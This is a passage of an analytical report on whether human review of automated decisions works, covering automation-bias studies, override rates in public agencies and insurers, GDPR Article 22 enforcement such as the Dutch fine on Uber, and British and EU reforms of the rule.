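Other research is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine had tested people on unfamiliar tasks, and these people were often online workers, who do best by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias had tested experts on their own kind of work. Where studies did find the bias among such experts, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no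 reason to review the AI's advice properly.

One older experiment does not fit this account. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The radiologists were doing a task from their own profession, and their expertise reduced the errors but did not prevent them.

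It is hard to say whether a loan clerk is more like a radiologist or an online worker. Like the radiologist, he knows his field, but if he has two minutes for each file and never hears what happened to the applicant, his incentives are closer to the online worker's.

### Offices where staff rarely disagreed

Experiments last an hour, but an official may use the same software for years. The best-known evidence from real offices predates 2025 and concerns systems much simpler than today's.

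From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, attributes this to advisers having too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on overriding. It adds that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

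Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, which can affect their parole. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, reported in 2021 that officials disagreed with it in 3.2 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites an outside audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that officers followed its recommendation 95 per cent of the time.

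In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system to pick out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and passed them to company doctors to reject. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the checks took place after patients had been treated. ProPublica also reported that the company expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, which is a concern for any safeguard that relies on people to contest their own refusals.

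Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how managers can produce the same result without forbidding anything. From 2016 to 2019, the welfare agency used a computer to compare claimants' reported income with tax records, and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and they had the power and probably the knowledge to stop a false debt. But the EDPS recounts that many processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded the number issued.

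### Screeners who caught the errors

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody told the screeners. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

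This is some of the best evidence for human review because the fault created a kind of accidental experiment. The screeners were doing their ordinary job and had no reason to expect bad scores, whereas participants in laboratory studies, where researchers plant the errors, may suspect a trick.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same office in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They calculated that following the score alone would have led the county to investigate Black and white children at rates 20 percentage points apart. The screeners' decisions reduced that gap to 9 points. Unlike the bankers and recruiters in Italy and Germany, the screeners shifted outcomes in a consistent direction. The smaller gap does not prove that their decisions were more accurate, since nobody knows for certain which children were in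 danger.

The screeners had an advantage over those professionals because they had spoken to the caller, and the score did not take account of what the caller said. If a neighbour reported shouting and the software gave a high score because of the family's old records, the screener could weigh what the neighbour said against the score. The screeners had also learned to assess calls before they had the tool. It is unclear whether people who have only ever worked with a score could do the same.

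### What an override rate can show

Suppose a lender's software decides 10,000 applications and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers override 100 of the decisions, or 1 per cent, and half of these overrides are correct. The reviewers therefore fix 50 mistakes and make 50 new ones, so the lender still has 500 wrong decisions.

If the software makes E mistakes, reviewers override O decisions, and a share p of the overrides is correct, the number of wrong decisions after review is E − O × (2p − 1). When p is one half, the number of wrong decisions stays the same however many decisions reviewers override.

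| Override rate | Share of overrides that are correct | Mistakes fixed | New mistakes | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 580 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 420 |
| 5% | 20% | 100 | 400 | 800 |
| 5% | 50% | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 5% | 80% | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 10% | 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

If the software makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, reviewers who override 1 per cent of the decisions can correct at most 100 mistakes, leaving at least 400. Reviewers who override 10 per cent cannot reduce the total number of mistakes, because at least 500 of their 1,000 overrides must be wrong.

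Reviewers need to be surprisingly accurate to reduce the number of mistakes. If software makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches four out of every five mistakes but wrongly reverses one in twenty correct decisions will fix 400 mistakes and add 475, raising the total to 575. If the software made 2,000 mistakes, the same reviewer would cut the total to 800. The second case fits the audit of Michigan's MIDAS system, which found that a smaller share of fraud accusations were wrong when a human had reviewed them. The comparison also supports Huq's suspicion that human review becomes less useful, and eventually harmful, as the software improves.

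The sums count all mistakes equally, but some may be worse than others. If the reviewer looks only at refusals, her new mistakes are loans that borrowers will not repay, and a legislature could reasonably think a wrongful refusal worse than a bad loan. She could also ask an applicant for another document before deciding whether to reverse a refusal, which should raise the share of her overrides that are correct.

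A low override rate therefore does not prove either that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions or that the software is good. If a lender's software makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and its reviewers correct all of them and change nothing else, they override 1 per cent of decisions and leave no mistakes, whereas the reviewers in the first example override the same share and leave 500. The rate can also understate how often staff disagree with the software, because an adviser who dislikes a result may change an answer in the questionnaire until the software produces the result he wants.

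The Polish figure is damning because of the rest of the evidence. If the algorithm had put almost everybody in the right group, 0.58 per cent would have been enough, but managers who prohibit overrides prevent anyone from finding out whether it did. Cigna's doctors could not have assessed claims in 1.2 seconds each. The Spanish and Catalan figures are harder to interpret. Many cases are obvious, so officers who agree with a risk score 95 per cent of the time may have reached the same view themselves in most cases.

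A lender can never fully know how often its software is wrong, because it finds out whether the people who got loans repay them but not whether the people it refused would have. It can work around this in two ways. It can have reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's answers, then compare their decisions with the software's. Or it can test reviewers with planted errors, provided it removes them before they reach an applicant. Airports already test luggage screeners this way. The EDPS describes software that projects fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells the screeners what they caught and missed.

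The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that the EU's own institutions use both methods and record how often staff override the system and how many errors they detect. It also warns against treating many overrides as a good sign. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS thinks an institution should fix the problem before putting the system into use. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, though, and no bank or government has to follow it.

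### Conditions that improve review

The most popular remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. A clerk who has already written "approve" needs a reason to change it to match the software's refusal, while a clerk who sees the refusal first can accept it if he finds nothing wrong with it.

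A newer trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), complicates this. In it, 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, those who gave their own view first scored 82 per cent, and those without AI scored 75 per cent. The difference between seeing the AI's analysis first and second could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine percentage points higher.

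This does not refute the older advice, because the AI in this trial was very good. Alone, it scored as well as the doctors who used it, so anything that made them follow its advice tended to help. Deciding first protects people from bad advice, though it may keep them from benefiting fully when the advice is good. A regulator concerned about cases where the software fails should still prefer that people decide first. Even in this trial, seeing the AI's analysis lowered the scores on diagnosis and next steps in 8 per cent of the cases where doctors had answered first.

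Everett and colleagues also noticed the opposite problem, that the doctor's answers can influence the AI's. When the AI received the doctor's answers before giving its own, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. An assistant that has seen the clerk's opinion may therefore repeat it, and seem to confirm it. The clerk and the software should each answer before seeing the other's answer, so that their views are independent.

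None of the laws requires a reviewer to decide before seeing the machine's output. The AI Act comes closest by requiring two people to separately confirm a biometric match, but both start from the machine's match. The obstacle is cost, because a bank saves hardly any labour by buying the software if a clerk must judge each application before seeing its score. The bank could limit the practice to a sample or to doubtful cases, as long as someone other than the software's supplier decides which cases are doubtful.

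Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working out one's own, but can otherwise increase it. A reviewer can easily check a refusal based on a missed payment in March against a bank statement, whereas citing "a combination of 40 factors" is hard to check and may only make the refusal look more scientific. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, which is a higher standard than being given reasons for it, but a provider could easily confuse the two.

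The evidence that time improves review is weaker than one would expect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the time participants took had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. After adjustment for age, attitudes and other differences, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Time seems necessary but not sufficient. Cigna's doctors could not have reviewed anything in a second, but an hour would not have helped a participant who did not understand the accounting rules. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift, which goes further than any of the legal texts.

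Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and without it a clerk cannot tell a good hunch from a prejudice. Airport screeners get feedback within seconds, but a loan may take years to default. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would let a bank delete the record of an override before anyone knew how the loan had turned out, and no rule obliges the bank to tell the clerk the outcome.

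The laws are strictest in requiring that reviewers have the power to change a decision. The Polish advisers had the formal authority that all of these laws require, but their managers would not tolerate its use. EDPS guidance recommends that staff be able to halt a system without fear of reprisal, but none of these laws includes such a specific protection for ordinary clerks who reverse more refusals than their managers will accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

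The Allegheny screeners suggest one more condition, that the reviewer should know something the software does not. The EU guidelines require a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, but if the bank's file contains only what the software has already used, the clerk has to try to predict more accurately than the software from the same facts. He would do better with the applicant's account of her missed payment. Under Article 22, she can insist on giving that account only after the refusal, so if she knows to ask for a review, it may be better informed than one a clerk carried out before the bank sent her its decision.

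## Whether organisations comply and regulators enforce

The Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had cut drivers off from the platform without anyone looking at their cases, and because Uber had told the drivers too little about it. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The Uber fine shows that a regulator is willing to enforce Article 22, but it is much weaker evidence that companies follow the norm of human authority when no regulator is paying attention to them.

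### The fine on Uber

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned the information that drivers received, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, €290 million in July 2024 for the transfers, and finally €825 million for the automated decisions.

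The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for conduct from 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The authority found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, as well as Article 13, which lists what a controller must tell people when it collects their data. Uber has since stopped both violations.

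Uber disputes much of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Uber said that suspensions for these reasons were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

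Uber's figure of 126 drivers is small for a company of its size. *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, a notice about the 2023 fine, mentions about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of those infringements, so 126 would be roughly one in a thousand. But Uber's figure covers only one year and one ground, and it leaves out the temporary suspensions, which may have affected many more people. The Dutch authority has not published its own count, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), so nobody outside the case knows how many drivers the software blocked.

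The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The actual fine was about 1.85 per cent of turnover, slightly less than Uber takes in during a week.

Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final decision. If the judges accept that people decided every permanent deactivation, the case will depend on the temporary ones. They would then have to decide how long a driver must be unable to work before the effect counts as significant. Being blocked for an hour on a quiet morning is hardly comparable to being refused a loan, but losing two weeks' income might be worse.

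The case was easy in one respect, because the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", in the CNIL's words. It did not have to assess a token reviewer, as the Amsterdam appeal court had done in 2023. A bank whose clerk signs every refusal therefore learns little from the decision about its own position. If banks learn only that they can be fined for having no clerk at all, they may add clerks who sign every refusal.

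### The record since 2018

Cases became more frequent only after the GDPR took effect in 2018, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*, which reprints the introduction to the Future of Privacy Forum's 2022 review. Legal scholars on the blog EU Law Analysis (2021) admitted that they and many colleagues had expected the new provisions to have no practical effect. They changed their minds when the Amsterdam court ordered Ola to explain its automatic deductions.

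The Future of Privacy Forum's review goes up to April 2022, and only 19 of its 70-odd items are court rulings. The items average about one per country per year over the four years since the GDPR took effect, even counting those that are guidance or date from before 2018. The review uses only public documents, so the true number of decisions is probably higher. Still, the number found is small for a rule that applies to every lender, insurer and large employer in Europe.

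Counting only Article 22 cases understates enforcement. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna conclude that the article's threshold is high, though courts and regulators often found that a decision met it. When they found that a decision did not meet it, or did not consider the question, they could apply other parts of the GDPR. French and Swedish schools had to give up facial recognition at their gates and in their classrooms because they had no lawful ground for it. The Dutch authority found a system for detecting benefit fraud discriminatory because it took account of claimants' dual nationality. In nearly every case where regulators found automated decision-making unlawful, they not only fined the organisation but also ordered it to stop the practice, delete the data or collect no more of it. Such an order helps the people affected more than a fine does, since the fine goes to the state.

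Two Italian decisions on Foodinho, which delivers meals through the Glovo app, give a rare view of what happened after a first penalty. In 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, examined how the company ranked riders in an "excellence system" and assigned orders to them with software called Jarvis. The authority accepted that this automation was necessary for the riders' contracts, so an exception to the prohibition applied. But Foodinho lacked the safeguards that Article 22(3) then requires, such as a way for riders to obtain human intervention. That summer the authority also fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million. According to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection supervisory authority fines two food delivery companies* (2021), Deliveroo had collected a disproportionate amount of data on its riders. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna add that neither company had checked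 whether its decisions about riders were accurate.

In November 2024 the Italian authority fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, lists Article 22(3) among the many provisions cited. The authority had opened the case on its own initiative and, according to its decision (Garante, 2024), carried out inspections from December 2022 to July 2023, well after the first penalty. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that the authority also ordered the company to prevent improper and discriminatory uses of reputation scores based on customer feedback. Foodinho may have improved some things between the two decisions, which may not concern the same features. But it had failed to do even what Koh calls complying to avoid a penalty, after a regulator had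 told it exactly which paragraph it was breaking.

Enforcement has recently spread beyond platform work. PPC Land mentions an Austrian decision of September 2025 that held automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting the site. These cases are closer to the loan example than the Uber case is, and they involve much less money.

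Companies may also not end up paying the fines that regulators announce. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. A Luxembourg court sent a €746 million fine on Amazon back to the regulator. Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024.

### How often people use the right

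The best figures on use come from the European Commission's *Special Eurobarometer 487a* (2019). Kantar surveyed 27,524 people across the EU in March 2019, ten months after the GDPR took effect. Some 41 per cent had heard of a right "to have a say when decisions are automated", which the questionnaire illustrated with an algorithm that decides on a loan. This was the least known of the six rights in the survey. Sixty-five per cent had heard of the right to see their data.

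Eight per cent said they had already used the right to have a say. That is hard to believe, because it would mean more than 30 million people across the EU had done so when regulators had decided only a handful of cases. Respondents may have counted any complaint to a customer service line about something a computer had done. The same survey found that 24 per cent had objected to direct marketing and 18 per cent had asked for their data. People can more easily recognise that they have done those things, whereas a refused borrower may not even know that software made the decision.

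Awareness may have risen since, but not enough to make the right a reliable safeguard. In April 2026 the Dutch authority published research showing that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. Awareness is probably relatively high in the Netherlands, since 87 per cent of people there had heard of the GDPR in 2019, compared with 44 per cent in France.

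Neither survey shows how many people got a decision changed, and there seems to be no Europe-wide count of requests or reversals. This gap is a problem for those who think the right to contest a decision matters most. Even a good count would be hard to interpret. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people, 30 of them ask for a review, and the lender reverses 20 of those refusals. The success rate of two in three might mean that only people with an obvious grievance asked, or that the software wrongly refused thousands of others who never did. The lender could find out by reviewing a random sample of the remaining 9,970, but no general rule in the GDPR requires it to publish the result.

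### What British organisations report

Most evidence about practice inside organisations is self-reported. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what its new guidance would cost and achieve, collects several British surveys. The regulator concludes from them that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently and oversight practices "vary widely".

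In one survey of organisations that use AI, 84 per cent said they check its output, 67 per cent said they check it significantly, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight at all. The answers suggest at least that managers know oversight is expected, but they don't establish that organisations properly check decisions about people. The survey covers all kinds of AI use, including many that involve no such decisions. Respondents could also decide for themselves what "significant checking" meant, so even the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could have reported it.

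Another survey found that 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10 per cent among large ones. According to the ICO, the low figure may understate how much machines decide, because many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" on the ground that a person is involved. The regulator infers that automation is common but that many systems keep some human involvement. That may be right, but the organisations themselves judged that this involvement was enough to justify the milder label, and a firm whose clerk merely signs off every score would probably choose it too.

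In 2024, 75 per cent of British financial firms surveyed used AI, and 55 per cent of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making. Only 2 per cent of these automated uses were fully autonomous. Most of the rest must have involved a person in some way, and whether the law's safeguards applied depended on what that person did. The survey classed 62 per cent of the automated uses as of low importance, so many of them probably raise no legal question. But some, such as automated credit scoring, can have serious effects on people.

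Since 2024 central government departments, unlike private companies, have had to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. By November 2025 the register listed more than 100 systems, including tools that score benefit claims for the risk of fraud. Inspectors can at least use the register to decide where to look.

The ICO's research on recruitment asked the public rather than employers. Participants highly valued fairness, transparency and meaningful human oversight, and had serious concerns about hiring decisions made entirely by software. They had a limited understanding of how such systems work and wanted clear information about when employers use them. In a separate government survey, 91 per cent of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input. So job applicants widely expect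 a human to be involved, but few can tell when an employer disregards that expectation.

### When employers decide whether a law applies to them

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, was supposed to make compliance visible. An employer that uses an automated tool to select candidates must have an independent auditor test it each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, must post a summary of the results online, and must notify applicants. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, much as a job-seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

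The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not cover it, because the law applies only where a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. An employer whose managers look at a software ranking before choosing whom to interview can say that the managers still decide. It does not have to disclose or explain this conclusion. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is obeying the law, breaking it, or exempt from it.

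Employers have an incentive to post nothing and hope that nobody asks, because posting an audit invites questions about its results, and possibly a discrimination claim if they are bad. This differs from the paper compliance that Edelman described, because most of the New York employers did not even produce the document.

Article 22 depends on a similar judgement, since a bank first decides for itself whether its clerk's involvement in a decision is meaningful. The GDPR is stricter, because the bank must be able to justify its conclusion to a regulator. But the public does not normally see the bank's impact assessment, so researchers could not repeat the New York study with European banks. They could not tell which refusals software had made, let alone whether the bank was right to count them as human decisions.

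The figure of 18 in 391 may not apply to Europe, where regulators can impose much larger fines and have longer experience with data protection. But the study suggests that a low rate of reported automated decisions, such as the British 1 per cent, is weak evidence that people are making the decisions.

### Two readings of the Uber fine

Supporters of the human-authority norm can point to how both sides argued. Monique Verdier, the deputy chair of the Dutch authority, justified the fine by saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Uber replied that people had reviewed the permanent deactivations. It did not argue that software may dismiss drivers if it is accurate enough. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning about American land mines, a company that offers this defence acknowledges the expectation of human review. But a competent lawyer would choose the same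 defence under Article 22, whatever anyone at Uber believed.

Sceptics can point out that the GDPR had applied for eight years before a regulator imposed a fine of this size for automated decisions, six years after the French complaint. By then the conduct was at least three and a half years old. The drivers also had help that most people lack. A human rights association took up their case, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group now preparing a class action for compensation, helped them seek data on how the algorithms affected their work. Someone refused a small bank loan is unlikely to find 170 others in the same position.

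Cross-border cases under the GDPR are generally slow, which makes the delay less damning. The other two fines from the same complaint took three and four years. Regulators also lack capacity, and in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that a growing volume of complaints, partly due to AI, was stretching them.

A more serious difficulty for the norm's supporters is that an ordinary company has little to fear from fines. The Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of its cases between 2018 and 2023. For a lender with a turnover of €100 million, a fine at the same rate as Uber's would be €1.85 million. At those odds, the expected cost is about €555 per case, less than a loan officer's weekly pay. This estimate is crude, since serious breaches surely carry higher odds than trivial ones, and an order to stop using the software could cost the lender far more than a fine.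 Even so, a lender that thought only about penalties would have little reason to employ real reviewers. If many lenders employ them anyway, they must have other reasons, such as habit, conviction, worry about bad publicity, or the belief that reviewers save money by catching mistakes.

Nobody knows how many organisations comply. Regulators mostly hear about companies that someone has complained about, so the enforcement record misses those that quietly have a person read every refusal. The available evidence suggests that regulators take the norm seriously and the public shares it, but the evidence that companies follow it unprompted is weak. The Foodinho decisions suggest that they don't, and the surveys suggesting that they do rely on what companies report about themselves.

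Better data could settle much of this. A regulator could pick 200 lenders at random, without waiting for complaints, and use their logs and staff rosters to see who reviewed refusals, how long they spent on them, and when they began doing so. If most lenders had proper reviewers before the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, they were probably following the norm without much pressure. If they hired them in the months after that judgment or after the Uber fine, they were reacting to the law. Uber's own records from around 2022 would also show whether it ended the automatic deactivations because of the investigation, the drivers' lawsuits, or complaints from its own staff.

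The best evidence of whether organisations have internalised the norm would come from decisions that the rule does not cover. Article 22 protects only human beings, so a bank needs no exception to let software refuse a loan to a limited company. If the bank has an officer read refusals of €10,000 to small companies as carefully as refusals of €10,000 to individuals, Article 22 is probably not the reason. Since the law changed in February 2026, British lenders that used to have people decide have also been freer to stop. A researcher could count their loan officers before and after that date and do the same for similar lenders in Ireland. The researcher would learn more about internalisation from this comparison than from any fine.

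## Whether lawmakers keep, copy or loosen the rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, so until February 2026 a British bank needed an exception to let software alone refuse an applicant. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that requirement for most decisions but kept the safeguards. The EU is considering a smaller change in the same direction. Other legislatures have copied parts of the European rule, and a few have written stricter rules for particular decisions.

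### Britain drops the ban and keeps the review

The Act lifted the general prohibition on solely automated decisions and allowed them with safeguards. To qualify for an exception, a bank no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract, that a law authorised it or that the applicant consented. It can rely on almost any ordinary ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. But it must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

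The Act keeps the old design for sensitive data. A significant decision based even partly on such data may be solely automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The Act also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground for purposes such as preventing crime, under which an organisation need not weigh its interests against the person's.

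How much the reform changes for a refused borrower depends on the bank. An online lender that could already claim that automated decisions were necessary has much the same duties as before. A bank with loan officers would have struggled to make that claim, but it can now send refusals that nobody has read, as long as it tells the applicants and deals properly with any objections. The old prohibition still protects an applicant if the bank's software treated her sick pay as a sign of illness.

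The government had considered deleting Article 22 altogether, as a taskforce recommended in 2021. Most respondents to its consultation opposed the idea, many because they valued the right to human review, and the government dropped it in 2022. The Conservatives' bill, which would have ended the general ban but kept the right to review, lapsed at the 2024 election. Labour's Act has nearly the same design.

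The EU did not treat the loss of the ban as decisive either. In December 2025 the European Commission, which knew about the Act, renewed its finding that British law protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. The finding lets companies send data from the EU to Britain without extra safeguards. The renewal could mean that the Commission regards the safeguards as the most important part of Article 22, but the Commission also had strong commercial reasons to keep data moving and was judging British data protection as a whole.

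### The Commission's new reading of "necessary"

A month before that finding, the Commission had proposed to loosen Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify several EU laws on data. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft from May, contains both the Commission's wording and the member states' changes.

The Commission proposed two changes to the article. The first would have replaced the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, which opens the article, with a list of the cases in which a controller may take one. The cases would have stayed the same: contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent. This would have made little logical difference, since a rule that a bank may automate only in three cases forbids it to do so in any other. The new wording would also have ended the old dispute over whether people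 must invoke the article, because there would have been no right left to invoke. But judges usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they would have had less reason to read a list of permissions that way.

The second change, which matters more, would apply the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a bank must consider less intrusive ways of reaching the same result, so a regulator can ask why its loan officers could not have decided. Under the proposal, the bank could use the exception even if its loan officers could have made the decision. The accompanying recital, a passage of the preamble that explains the article, keeps a duty to choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated options, but the bank would not have to compare them with a decision by a loan officer.

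The word "necessary" would then restrict lenders very little. A lender must decide whether to grant a loan before agreeing to it, so some decision is always necessary, and if nobody may ask whether a person could have made it, nearly every automatic refusal qualifies. For decisions about contracts, the result would be close to the British design. The prohibition would still restrict automated decisions mainly where there is no contract, as when a public authority uses an algorithm to cut a benefit without a law that allows it.

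The Commission justified the amendment by saying it would increase legal certainty. According to Turki, the Commission estimated that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers far more than Article 22. The Commission carried out no full impact assessment, so nobody knows how many decisions the change would affect.

The better argument for the amendment is that the present rule rewards lenders for employing fewer people. A lender with fewer staff can more easily claim that automation is necessary, so a bank with 300 loan officers could improve its legal position by dismissing them. This is hard to defend in a rule on human involvement. Lawmakers could also have fixed the problem by stating that hiring too few people does not make automation necessary. That would have cost online lenders a great deal, which is probably why the Commission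 did not propose it.

More than 100 civil society organisations attacked the package as a covert attempt to dismantle Europe's digital protections, though Article 22 was not their main concern. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus*, a critique from workers' perspective, calls a new definition of personal data the most dangerous element. Under that definition, information would be personal only for those able to identify the person behind it. Each company in a chain of employers and software suppliers might then say that it could not identify anyone. The definition also matters for automated decisions because Article 22 is part of a law that applies only to personal data.

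### The member states put the prohibition back

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected the new opening early. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the first compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The explanatory note accompanying the second text in April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the text preserves "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the article's character as a right, as several delegations had demanded.

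The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS delivered a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. White reports that they objected to the new definition of personal data, which the EDPS said would narrow the concept significantly. The Council's presidency says it took the opinion into account when preparing the April text, but attributes the wording on automated decisions to the delegations.

On contractual necessity, the member states gave the Commission most of what it wanted but moved it to a recital. Recital 38 of their April text explains that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. The May draft adds that a human's ability to make the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. The Council therefore formally kept the prohibition but made the exception that lenders use most easier to meet.

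How far it softened the exception depends on how much weight judges give to a recital. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, complains that much of what remained of the Commission's GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, and that recitals are not binding. That is correct, and a recital cannot override an article. But "necessary" is vague, and EU judges regularly use recitals to interpret vague words, as the CJEU did in the SCHUFA case. A bank sued over an automatic refusal would quote recital 38 in its defence and would probably get some benefit from it, though less than from a sentence in the article.

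Neither side was happy with the result. Svenskt Näringsliv, the main Swedish business federation, wrote in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("the Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") that the package had moved in entirely the wrong direction. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry called the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far.

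The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection"), reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany complained about cookie rules and the missing impact assessment. White's summary of the agreement covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions. The May draft therefore remains the best guide to what the member states want from Article 22.

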